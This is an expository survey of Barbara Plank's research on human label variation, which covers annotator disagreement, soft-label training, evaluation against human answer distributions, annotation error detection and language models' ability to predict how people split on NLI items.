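# Barbara Plank on human label variation and the data used to align language models

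## From part-of-speech tags to a general question about labels, 2014 to 2021

Barbara Plank is a professor at LMU Munich who works on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. Most of that software learns from examples that people have labelled, and developers usually treat one label per example as the truth. Plank argues that when people label the same text differently, the differences are often informative, and that researchers should keep them when they build datasets, train models and test them. Plank (2022) named this phenomenon in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, but the argument goes back to 2014 and the task of deciding which part of speech a word belongs to.

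Plank wrote her doctorate at the University of Groningen on adapting parsers (programs that work out the grammar of a sentence) to new kinds of text. She was at the University of Copenhagen at the time of the 2014 papers, and at the IT University of Copenhagen by 2021. She now holds the Chair for AI and Computational Linguistics in Munich, where she directs MaiNLP, a lab whose stated aim is "human-facing NLP".

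The common thread in Plank's work is variation in language. Software trained on newspapers makes more mistakes on tweets or dialect, and Plank has tried to narrow that gap in much of her work, from domain adaptation (adapting a model to text unlike its training data) to DIALECT, a project funded by the European Research Council. Her publications listed on the Munich Center for Machine Learning's page *Research Group Barbara Plank* include a 2025 test set with four hours of read speech in Franconian, Bavarian and Alemannic dialects. With Max Müller-Eberstein, a doctoral student in Copenhagen until 2024, she has also studied training dynamics, or how a model's internal encoding of language changes during training. Disagreement between annotators is a further kind of variation, in how people read text rather than how they write it. In her October 2022 keynote, *Is Human Label Variation Really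 so Bad for AI?*, Plank (2022) classed this disagreement as "fortuitous data", a by-product that others can learn from, like the hyperlinks in a web page, and marked it as ready to use but hard to get.

### How people make labelled data

It is hard to get because of how projects produce labels. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Plank co-wrote, describes the usual methods. A single expert can label everything, but the dataset then reflects that person's biases. More often, two or three experts label each item and someone resolves the conflicts. For large datasets, projects recruit a crowd of mostly non-expert annotators and either take the majority vote or fit a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is. All of these methods produce one gold label per item.

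To check the work, projects measure agreement. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. Some of that would happen by luck, so Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In a sample of 500 tweets that Plank used in 2014, two annotators gave the same tag to 88% of the words, and kappa was 0.84, which implies that they would have agreed on about 25% of the words by chance. Projects commonly take a high kappa as a sign of good data, and so treat every disagreement as a defect.

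Suppose five people tag the word "social" in "social media", and three choose adjective while two choose noun. The annotator-level labels are the five separate answers. The gold label, chosen by majority vote, is adjective, and the soft label is the distribution 0.6 adjective, 0.4 noun. Both can be computed from the five answers, but the five answers can't be recovered from the gold label.

Much of Plank's later work uses natural language inference (NLI). Annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral); older datasets offer only a yes or a no. Uma and colleagues give the example of a boy who laughs as he reaches for a balloon, and ask whether it follows that he plays with the balloon. They also cite a 2019 study by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, whose annotators disagreed on at least 20% of the pairs.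 A model that allowed several clusters of answers fitted unseen judgments better than a model with a single cluster, which is hard to explain if the disagreements were random errors around one true answer. Preference data, in which people mark the better of two model answers, is produced in the same way and raises the same question of whether each item has one true answer.

### Tagging without guidelines

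Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, asked whether annotators' disagreements follow a pattern even in part-of-speech tagging, a task that seems to leave little room for honest disagreement. They had people with linguistics degrees tag newspaper text, transcribed conversation and tweets using a coarse set of 12 tags, with 500 sentences or tweets from each source annotated twice. They deliberately gave the annotators no guidance on hard cases.

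Annotators confused similar pairs of tags across different kinds of text. They split over whether "out" in "get out" is an adposition (the class that includes prepositions) or a particle, whether "stone" in "stone lion" is an adjective or a noun, and whether "my" is a pronoun or a determiner. Plank and her co-authors ranked the tag pairs by how often annotators confused them and compared the rankings for each kind of text. The rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) ranged from 0.644 between conversation and newspaper text to 0.869 between conversation and tweets. Tag frequency alone probably doesn't explain this similarity. If tags were confused more often just because they were common, nouns and verbs would be confused most, but annotators agree well on both.

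Lay people confused much the same tags as experts did. When 177 crowdworkers tagged tweets, their confusions correlated at 0.493 with those of experts tagging newspaper text. The correlation between French social media and English tweets was only 0.288, which is statistically significant but weak, so the evidence that disagreements are systematic is much stronger across kinds of English than across languages.

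To check whether the shared pattern was just a shared mistake, Plank and colleagues searched the newspaper sample for identical strings of words in which the same word had received different tags, and collected 440 such conflicts. Three annotators with doctorates in linguistics then judged whether each tag was plausible in its context. About 20% of the conflicting annotations were errors. Since annotators agree on most words, that comes to less than 2% of all annotations. The team also asked nine linguistics faculty members for their favourite analysis of ten of the hard examples, and they disagreed on eight.

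The 2% figure counts only errors that show up as disagreements, so it misses any mistake that both annotators make. An analysis can also be plausible without being right, and Plank and her co-authors explicitly do not claim that both analyses of a hard case are equally good. The faculty survey is more persuasive evidence, though small, because its nine respondents had to commit to an answer. An attempt to detect the errors automatically was less successful. A classifier using only surface features of the words reached an F1 score of about 70% (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 100% is perfect).

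### A smaller penalty for debatable mistakes

If people reliably confuse certain tags, a program that confuses the same tags has not made a serious error. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) built that idea into training in *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*. They trained on two combined Twitter datasets that contradicted each other, so an ordinary learner would get conflicting corrections. In the phrase "will you come out to the", one dataset tags "out" and "to" as adpositions and the other tags them as particles.

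Their tagger is a perceptron, a simple learner that keeps a list of weights w and changes them only after a mistake. In the two-class case, with the gold label y equal to +1 or −1, the loss on an example x is

γ(ŷ, y) · max(0, −y · (w·x))

where ŷ is the predicted label. For whole sentences the corresponding update is

w ← w + γ(ŷ, y) · [Φ(x, y) − Φ(x, ŷ)]

Here Φ lists the features that go with a tagging of the sentence, so the update raises the weights behind the correct tags and lowers the weights behind the wrong guess. In a standard perceptron γ is always 1. Plank and her co-authors tried two replacements, both estimated from the 500 doubly annotated tweets. One sets γ to the annotators' F1 agreement on the gold tag. The other is

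γ(ŷ, y) = 1 − P(one annotator chooses ŷ and the other chooses y)

with the probability averaged over the two orders.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the confusion probability of adposition and particle is 0.2, the gold tag for "out" is adposition, and the tagger guesses particle. The weight linking "out" to adposition is 0.3 and the weight linking it to particle is 0.5. With γ = 0.8, they become 1.1 and −0.3. A standard perceptron would move them to 1.3 and −0.5, and this one would also make a full update if no annotator confused the two tags. The example treats the confusion probability as a share of one tag's uses. Taken literally, the formula gives a share of all words in the sample. With 88% agreement, that share could not exceed 0.06 for any pair of tags, so the updates would shrink very little.

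The gains were small and fairly consistent. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.6% and from 83.8% to 84.3% on two test sets from an outside Twitter corpus, and from 82.7% to 83.3% on the team's own 200 tweets. It improved under each of three methods of preventing overfitting. Weighting by F1 agreement did worse, and much worse on held-out tweets from the training corpora, probably because it ignores which tag the model predicted and so reduces the penalty for any mistake on a difficult tag, even an implausible one.

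Plank and colleagues also fed the tags into other programs. Chunking, which groups words into phrases, improved from 76.20 to 76.42 F1 on one test set and from 68.49 to 68.97 on another. Name recognition improved on two test sets and got slightly worse on a third. The researchers report no significance tests, and several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. There is better support for the finding that a few hundred tweets labelled twice were enough to change how a tagger learned from a much larger corpus labelled once.

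### Predicting the gold label and the spread together

The 2014 loss gives every adposition–particle confusion the same discount, whatever the word. With several labels per item, a model can learn how debatable each item is. Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Black & White*, did this with a neural network that has two outputs. One predicts the gold label. The other predicts the soft label, and the two share most of the network, so whatever helps with one task can affect the other. The total loss is a plain sum:

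loss = −log Q₁(gold label) + D(P, Q₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the two predicted distributions, P is the soft label, and D measures the distance between P and Q₂. Fornaciari and colleagues compared three choices for D:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/Q₂(i))
- inverse KL divergence: Σ Q₂(i) log₂(Q₂(i)/P(i))
- cross-entropy: −Σ P(i) log₂ Q₂(i)

If the annotators split 0.6 to 0.4 and the network predicts 0.9 to 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.45 bits and the inverse about 0.33. Both are zero when the network predicts 0.6 to 0.4. KL penalises low probability on labels that annotators used, so it favours broad predictions, while the inverse penalises probability placed where annotators put little, and favours narrow ones. Cross-entropy differs from KL only by a term that depends on the annotators and not on the network, so it should train the network in much the same way.

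They tested two tasks, tagging and stemming. For tagging, they used the tweets that the 177 crowd annotators had labelled, with a separate test set from the 2014 work. In stemming, the network decides whether a proposed stem belongs to a word. The figures below are percentages, each averaged over ten runs.

| Task and measure | Gold label only | With KL | With inverse KL | With cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
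| Tagging, cross-validation, accuracy | 85.73 | 86.62 | 86.55 | 86.76 |
| Tagging, cross-validation, F1 | 85.00 | 85.90 | 85.88 | 85.98 |
| Tagging, separate test set, accuracy | 85.84 | 85.93 | 86.29 | 86.27 |
| Tagging, separate test set, F1 | 74.56 | 75.04 | 75.04 | 75.13 |
| Stemming, accuracy | 73.59 | 75.63 | 77.09 | 75.26 |
| Stemming, F1 | 57.57 | 55.58 | 58.41 | 55.92 |

Fornaciari and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that their method always improves significantly on the single-task network. On the separate test set, the accuracy gain with standard KL is not significant, and neither are any of the F1 gains. In stemming, F1 falls with two of the three loss functions. The 2014 tagger had already reached 83.6% on that separate test set, so a neural network and different training data added about two points, and the soft labels added less than half a point more.

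They ruled out extra information as the explanation for the gains. The two-task network had received some because the gold labels did not match the crowd's majority votes. When they trained the main task on majority votes instead, both tasks drew on the same answers, and accuracy still rose in every condition. In stemming, it rose from 71.34% to as much as 77.47%, although F1 fell under all three losses.

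### The case widens in 2021

Whether any of this carries over to other tasks was the subject of the survey. Uma and colleagues compared training methods on six datasets covering language and images, and the datasets differ enormously. One image collection, LabelMe, has about 2.5 labels per picture; another, CIFAR-10H, has 51, from annotators who were right 95% of the time. Disagreement and quality also come apart. In an entailment dataset with ten labels per item, nearly 92% of the items drew more than one answer, yet the majority vote matched the gold label in 90% of cases. For the tagged tweets, mostly with five labels each, 48% of the items drew more than one answer and the majority matched gold only 80% of the time. (Ten annotators have more chances to produce a dissenter than five, which accounts for some of the contrast.)

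No method did best in every case. On large datasets with many judgments per item from good annotators, training directly on soft labels beat training on gold or aggregated labels, whether the test compared predictions with gold labels or with the annotators' distribution. On other datasets, combining gold and soft labels generally did best against the gold labels. The ranking also depended heavily on the test. This result is more modest than the claim that keeping disagreement improves a model, but it is more useful because a project can use it to decide what annotation to pay for. Plank later summed up the evidence similarly, writing that learning directly from unmerged labels had so far shown more promise for classifying images than for language.

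To get others to try, the group ran a competition within SemEval, a series of shared tests for language systems. For *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) provided five datasets with ready-made base models. In one dataset, which was close to modern preference data, five crowd workers saw two short texts and chose the funnier. The organisers scored systems by F1 against the gold label and, as a soft score, by cross-entropy against the annotators' distribution (lower is better). Over 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted results. Two others explained that they had failed to come up with a new method.

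So the comparison that matters is the organisers' own, between the same base model trained on majority votes and on soft labels.

| Dataset | F1, majority vote | F1, soft labels | Cross-entropy, majority vote | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 0.753 | 0.767 | 2.263 | 1.084 |
| New or already mentioned entity | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.397 | 0.273 |
| LabelMe images | 0.806 | 0.833 | 2.833 | 1.691 |
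| CIFAR-10H images | 0.646 | 0.698 | 2.610 | 1.052 |

The drop in cross-entropy is partly a result of the measure itself, which penalises overconfidence, because training on majority votes makes a model confident. The F1 gains are better evidence, since F1 does not favour soft labels. But the one outside team beat both versions on CIFAR-10H by training a stronger network on majority votes, with an F1 of 0.769 and a cross-entropy of 0.827. The stronger network helped more than better use of the labels did, even on cross-entropy, the score designed to reward better use of the labels.

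In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), Basile, Fell, Plank and colleagues challenge how models are scored. They trace disagreement to the annotator (people differ over what is hateful), to the item (language is ambiguous, or several labels fit) and to the context (the same person may answer differently on another day). If several answers can be right, they argue, accuracy against one of them measures the wrong thing. Machine translation metrics have long accepted several reference translations, and metrics for tagging or inference should likewise accept several answers.

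Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman proposed in 2009 to evaluate only on items where annotators agree, and in 2021 Samuel Bowman and George Dahl wanted to remove biases and artefacts from test data. Basile and colleagues reply that removing disputed items throws away information and hides what the task is really like. They also argue that it is unnecessary, because a model can predict the whole distribution of answers, or researchers can score predictions against each annotator separately and average the results.

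The reply is a good argument against deleting hard items but a weaker one for any particular replacement, and Basile and colleagues admit that the field had no consensus on one. *Beyond Black & White*, from the same circle, still scored its models only against gold labels, and Plank later cited it as an example of that habit. Basile and colleagues also include lapses of attention among their sources of disagreement, under context. This creates a problem because a soft label counts a lapse the same as a considered reading, so a model scored against the full distribution is rewarded for predicting people's mistakes. In the 2014 newspaper sample, mistakes made up about a fifth of the conflicting tags.

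## The 2022 paper on human label variation, and the problem of annotation errors

In the 2022 paper, Plank accepts that a gold label, a single right answer, makes sense where people largely agree, for example on whether a picture shows a bird or whether "learn" is a verb. It often makes less sense once language is involved. People differ over whether a comment is toxic, or whether someone who answers "Everything ok?" by complaining about an agent means yes or no.

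Researchers already had many names for differences in how people label the same item. Linguists wrote of hard cases, computer vision researchers of human uncertainty, and researchers in human-computer interaction of contested labels. Plank proposed "human label variation" to cover all of them, and avoided "disagreement" because it implies that two views can't both hold. Variation may arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is uncertain, people genuinely disagree, or a question has several correct answers. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention.

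Human label variation is informative almost by definition, since the term covers only plausible differences. But it is difficult to decide which differences in a real dataset are plausible. Plank acknowledged this, writing that the field had largely overlooked error detection and needed more theory on what separates an error from a hard case.

Plank's main complaint in the paper is that researchers usually address data, training or evaluation, and seldom all three together. If a dataset keeps only majority votes, a model can learn nothing else from it. If a project trains a model on every annotator's answer but scores it by accuracy against gold labels, the score will miss much of what the training gained. Suppose annotators split 0.6 to 0.4 on an item. A model that gives the majority label a probability of 0.99 gets the same credit as one that gives it 0.6, though only the 0.6 matches the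 annotators.

Plank sorts training methods by whether they resolve variation or embrace it. Methods that resolve it either aggregate the labels into one or filter out items with low agreement. Aggregation keeps only one answer even when two are right. Emily Jamison and Iryna Gurevych found in 2015 that training only on high-agreement items sometimes made a model worse.

Methods that make use of label variation either learn from the unmerged labels alone or enrich the gold label with them. The simplest method repeats an item in the training data once for each label it received. Methods that enrich the gold label include Plank's 2014 loss and the two-output network of 2021. The 2014 loss needs only a small doubly annotated sample, but a network that predicts each annotator separately needs several labels per item throughout the training set.

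Plank points out that most papers introducing such methods, including Plank's own *Beyond Black & White*, tested them only against gold labels. To address these problems, Plank recommends that projects release annotator-level labels, even if only for a small subset, and document how they made the dataset. Where they can do so responsibly, they should add details such as the annotators' backgrounds and how long each answer took. Researchers should also score models against the distribution of human answers, not just the top label. Plank suggests, without testing it, that richer labels might let projects manage with fewer items, and warns that amplifying some people's voices might harm others.

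### Perspectivism, and tasks that need one answer

A year earlier, Valerio Basile, Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Michael Fell had made similar recommendations in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021). They argued for perspectivism, the view that datasets and models should keep annotators' differing perspectives. The 2023 conference version, by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Weak perspectivists collect many judgments per item but may still merge them into one label, while strong perspectivists keep all the judgments through training or testing.

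Cabitza and colleagues extend the argument to medicine. In one study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues take this to mean that the majority answer represented the radiologists poorly. That worry is reasonable for opinions but weaker for diagnoses, because a majority can be right more often than any of its members.

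Both Plank and the perspectivists want annotator-level labels, and neither assumes a single truth. But human label variation is a phenomenon in data, while perspectivism is a position on what to do about it that focuses on the people who gave the answers. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) surveys work that tries to model people's points of view and leaves out work that uses disagreement only to build a better classifier. A soft label is of limited use for modelling points of view, because a 0.6 to 0.4 split doesn't record who gave which answer. Plank's term also covers variation unrelated to worldview, such as a single reader seeing two meanings in a sentence.

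The two communities overlap. Frenda and colleagues' survey drew on 15 papers from the first NLPerspectives workshop, in 2022, and Plank co-wrote a paper for the fourth, in 2025. But they have not settled on a shared vocabulary. The survey's glossary lists inattention and poor task design among the causes of label variation, although Plank's definition excludes both.

Keeping every perspective is the wrong choice for some purposes. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one view set out in guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive data. An engineer enforcing a social media company's content policy needs a model that applies the policy consistently, whatever the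 annotators think of it. In a prescriptive project, a disagreement means someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the project should fix either problem. Röttger and colleagues don't rank the two approaches, but they object to datasets whose makers never chose between them, because such data neither represent the range of opinion nor follow a consistent rule.

To show the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Annotators who said whether they personally felt a post was hateful reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.20. Those with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A control group with only a short definition of hate speech reached 0.15, so a definition alone did not improve agreement.

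All three groups read the same posts, so the instructions, not the text, accounted for much of the variation. The label the guidelines call for may still be wrong. Someone has to decide which view the guidelines will follow, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can disregard minority beliefs, though writing the guidelines down at least lets others see the choice and object. The result also suggests that a longer manual might have removed some of the disagreement in the 2014 tagging study.

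Whether a label counts as an error can also depend on the annotation guidelines. *Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which Plank co-wrote, examined conflicting labels for named entities (mentions of people, places, organisations and the like). Of 200 conflicts between two versions of an English dataset, 80% came from changed guidelines, 10.5% from annotator error and 9.5% from ambiguous text. In a new Bavarian dataset, which two people had annotated independently and nobody had reconciled, annotator error accounted for 67.2% of 64 conflicts. But many of these errors would have been acceptable under some version of the English guidelines. One example is the choice between place and organisation for the supermarket chain Edeka when someone is going there.

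### Asking annotators to check themselves

Standard error detectors are a poor remedy for the mistakes among unmerged labels, because they assume one true label per item. Weber and Plank (2023), in *ActiveAED*, score each label y of an item x by how strongly a model prefers some other label y′, averaged over the E rounds of training:

score = (1/E) · Σ [max p(y′|x) − p(y|x)]

A person corrects the 50 labels with the highest scores, the program retrains on the corrected data, and the cycle repeats. This method beat three existing detectors on seven of eight datasets, by up to six percentage points. But Weber and Plank simulated the person with known corrections and left label variation to future work. Such a detector could easily flag a rare but valid reading for the same reason it flags a mistake.

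In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) turned to the annotators instead. Four people (master's students in computational linguistics and the study's first author) labelled 500 NLI items. They could give an item several labels but had to explain each in a sentence, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four combined.

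An annotator self-validates a label-explanation pair by answering yes to their own explanation. Peers validate the pair if at least two of the other three annotators answer yes. A label counts as an error if no annotator who chose it for that item self-validates an explanation for it.

One item is about Jesuits in Asia. In the first sentence, some people make little effort to convert the inhabitants to Christianity or to expand inland, despite the Jesuit presence. In the second, that presence helped to convert the inhabitants and allowed the expansion. All four annotators chose contradiction. Annotator 1 also chose entailment, but with an explanation about a speaker who does not understand, which has nothing to do with Jesuits and may have been meant for another item. In the second round all four annotators, including Annotator 1, rejected that explanation, so entailment is an error. One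 annotator endorsing their own explanation is enough to keep a label. Contradiction stands because three annotators endorsed theirs, while Annotator 2 answered "I don't know".

A majority vote would have dropped entailment there too. It would have done worse on an item about whether people who can "savor" the sadness of human misery will be delighted by it. One annotator chose entailment because savouring implies delight, and stood by it. Two chose neutral, and one of them stood by it. The fourth took "savor" to mean "understand" and chose contradiction, but later withdrew it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues discard only contradiction and keep both entailment and neutral, whereas a majority vote would have kept only neutral.

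The procedure depends on people recognising their own mistakes, but someone may stand by a bad label or abandon a defensible one after reading the other explanations. On an item about newspaper prices, one annotator withdrew a contradiction label that two of the three peers accepted.

Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 before validation to 0.50 for self-validated labels and 0.69 for peer-validated ones. Alpha is similar to kappa but here allows several labels per annotator. Part of the rise comes from the procedure, since dropping labels that most peers reject usually brings the remaining ones closer together. A good deal of variation remained, which is more informative. The average item had 1.76 labels at first, 1.50 after self-validation and 1.28 after peer validation.

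Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained self-identified errors. Their strict definition can't produce that figure. It counts only 129 of the 878 labels as errors (counting each label once per item), so at most 129 items could contain one. The higher figure probably counts every item on which an annotator did not endorse one of their own explanations.

The items come from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 crowd judgments per item. Its makers deliberately picked items that had split the original annotators, so neither rate is an estimate for NLI data in general. With only four annotators, one careless or unusually self-critical person could also change the results considerably.

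The study then tested whether other methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision, given here in percent, is higher when the errors are nearer the top of the ranking.

| Basis of the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Metadata Archaeology (older detector) | 17.7 | 18.3 |
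| Datamaps (older detector) | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46.0 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42.0 |
| Peers' "yes" judgments | 46.5 | 47.0 |

The older detectors, which track a model's confidence in each label during training, had only the labels, while the GPT models also received the explanations, so the comparison is not quite fair. Weber-Genzel and colleagues infer from the human scores that a few trained annotators detect errors better than a large crowd. Some of that advantage may come from their definition of an error, because a label given by more annotators has more chances to be endorsed. The best result, 50.4, came from ranking labels by the four annotators' votes and breaking ties with Datamaps.

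Even so, more than half of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most suspicious were valid, and most of those came from items with more than one valid answer. A project that deleted the suspicious labels would lose much of the variation that Plank wants to keep.

### Replacing the explanations with generated ones

Two rounds of expert annotation are expensive, so Zuo, Plank and Peng (2026), in *EVADE*, tried using language models for both. They had four open models (a small and a large version each of Llama and Qwen) write every distinct explanation they could for each label, then score their own explanations from 0 to 1. If all the explanations for a label score below a threshold, the label counts as an error. Three of the four models explained all three labels for practically every item, so identifying errors depended entirely on the scores.

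The method was not good at finding the errors the human annotators had admitted. The best of 12 combinations of model and prompt reached an average precision of 26.8, slightly above Datamaps but below GPT-4 with human explanations. Four of the combinations did no better than random order.

Zuo and colleagues also removed errors from the human labels, trained small models on the rest, and compared their predictions with the answers of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers. Removing the errors that people had found made the fit worse. For BERT, KL divergence rose from 0.170 to 0.251 and F1 fell from 0.584 to 0.550. Removing the errors that language models had found raised F1 in all 12 combinations, but KL divergence was never lower than with the errors left in. The abstract's claim that removing machine-detected errors works better than removing human-detected ones is mostly right, but BERT predicted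 the spread of answers best with the errors left in.

That doesn't mean the errors were valid labels. The crowd made mistakes too, so cleaner training data may match its answers less well. Since KL divergence favours broad predictions, a low value also doesn't show that the training labels were informative. Before scoring, the three over-generous models had in effect given each label a probability of one third on every item. Training BERT on those uninformative labels produced a KL divergence of 0.118, lower than the 0.170 from the experts' labels. Scoring did help, since the best set of generated labels reduced the divergence to 0.072.

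### One shared truth or several

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed VariErr to ask whether its annotators were aiming at the same truth in the first place. They start from survey research, which treats an answer as a true value plus error. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours on one occasion and four on another. For annotation, they write

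Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where Y is the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t, μ is the item's true label, β the item's difficulty, ρ the annotator's stable tendencies, and σ passing influences such as tiredness. (Because labels are categories, the sum stands for an underlying tendency that sets the probability of each answer.) To allow for human label variation, they give each annotator a truth of their own:

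μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here δ is a stable difference in how annotator i reads item j, such as a different threshold for what is offensive. If someone finds sarcasm offensive but keeps failing to notice it, that belongs in ρ.

Chew and colleagues first compared two definitions of error. The first assumes that each item has one true label, the one whose explanations received the most "yes" judgments, and counts any other label as an error. Errors of this kind varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). The second definition allows each annotator a separate truth and counts an explanation as an error if its own author later rejects it. These errors varied widely between annotators (1.19) but hardly at all between items (0.05). They attribute this to stable personal tendencies, but there were only four annotators, and one who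 was quick to withdraw answers could produce the same pattern.

Annotators were more likely to depart from the consensus on ambiguous items (about nine times the odds), but less likely to reject their own labels for them (an odds ratio of 0.68). Chew and colleagues suggest that annotators find their own readings of such items coherent even when others disagree. However, they call an item ambiguous when annotators validated more than one label for it, so both findings partly follow from that definition. A second valid label is already a departure from the consensus, and a label is less likely to make an item ambiguous if the annotator who gave it later rejects it.

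Their more direct test models the probability that judge k accepts annotator i's explanation for item j:

logit P(accept) = α + annotatorᵢ + judgeₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ

If there is one truth, the differences between items should be by far the largest. Several truths would instead make the differences between annotators and between annotator–judge pairs the largest, because certain people would keep accepting each other's reasoning. The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for annotators.

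Chew and colleagues' own criterion doesn't support their conclusion that individual truths describe the data better. It requires annotator and pair variance far above item variance, and both are far below it. They also treat variance between judges as evidence for individual truths, but some judges may just be stricter than others. The 16 pairs include each annotator's judgments of their own work, so the pair variance may partly reflect people's preference for their own explanations. The numbers better fit a mixture in which some items are hard for everyone and some differences between people are stable. Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to show such a mixture, and they caution that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or a training background.

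The answer affects how a project should spend its money. Chew and colleagues recommend clearer items and instructions if items cause most of the variation, and keeping the disagreement and collecting repeated judgments and background information if annotators do. Telling the two apart reliably would take more annotators than VariErr had, each labelling the same items more than once, and few datasets come close to that.

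## Whether language models can reproduce the spread of human answers, 2022 to 2026

Few projects can pay dozens of annotators to label each item, so a language model that could estimate how people would split would save a lot of money. Testing this requires a dataset that records the split in detail, and much of the research uses ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* It contains 100 labels for each of 4,645 English items. About two thirds are items from the NLI datasets SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The rest come from αNLI, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for how a situation changed.

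### Scoring a distribution

On one ChaosNLI item, about technology advancing in waves, 82 people chose one label, 17 another and 1 the third. Suppose one model gives these labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and another gives 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. Both rank the majority label first, so both count as correct. But the KL divergence from the human distribution is about 0.34 nats for the first model and 0.004 for the second (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The first model's divergence is higher because it gave almost no probability to the label that 17 people chose.

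KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few such items can dominate an average. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this because it never exceeds 1 bit. It averages the two distributions, measures the KL divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. It is also the same in both directions. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Total variation distance is simpler. It is the share of probability that would have to move between labels to make the distributions match, which is 0.16 for the first model and 0.02 for the second.

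Calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, also needs rethinking when people disagree. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every item and a model reproduces that split exactly. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only 60%. By this measure the model is underconfident by 0.4, and it could reduce that error only by departing from the human split.

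Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, which Plank co-wrote, propose comparing the model with people item by item. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance,

DistCE(x) = ½ Σ |f(c|x) − π(c|x)|

where f is the model's probability for label c and π is the share of people who chose it. Two looser measures compare only how evenly the probability is spread, or only the order of the labels.

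They tested RoBERTa, a small language model, on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. A perfect copy of the human distribution had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that flattens or sharpens all of a model's predictions, cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the human distributions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction reduced the number of very poor matches, but also the number of near-perfect ones.

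The usual measure is still useful for estimating how often a model's answer will match the majority, but it can't show whether the model's uncertainty resembles people's. Baan, Plank and others extended the discussion to generated text in their 2023 survey *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*.

### A few explanations instead of a hundred votes

Beiduo Chen, a doctoral student in Plank's lab, has led several attempts to obtain human label distributions from language models. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 341 items that appear in both ChaosNLI and VariErr, where four annotators had explained their labels. They gave Llama 3 and Mixtral each item as a multiple-choice question, with or without the four explanations.

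They did not use the written answer. Instead, they took the model's scores for A, B and C as the first token (the first unit of text it would write) and converted the scores s into probabilities in one of two ways:

p(j) = sⱼ / Σ s  or  p(j) = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The first is linear normalisation and the second is softmax, where a higher temperature τ gives a flatter distribution. They set τ to 20, and they averaged over all six orders of the options because models tend to favour option A.

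The table compares several sets of distributions with ChaosNLI's. The model rows use linear normalisation, and "with explanations" means the model received one explanation at a time, with its label. The last column gives the F1 score of a RoBERTa model trained on each set and tested on other ChaosNLI items.

| Source of the distributions | KL divergence | Total variation distance | Distance correlation | RoBERTa F1 |
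|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third for every label | 0.364 | 0.350 | 0 | – |
| VariErr's four annotators | 3.604 | 0.296 | 0.688 | 0.589 |
| MNLI's five labels per item | 1.242 | 0.295 | 0.795 | 0.604 |
| Mixtral | 0.433 | 0.340 | 0.609 | 0.466 |
| Mixtral with explanations | 0.245 | 0.239 | 0.719 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3 | 0.259 | 0.284 | 0.689 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3 with explanations | 0.243 | 0.273 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

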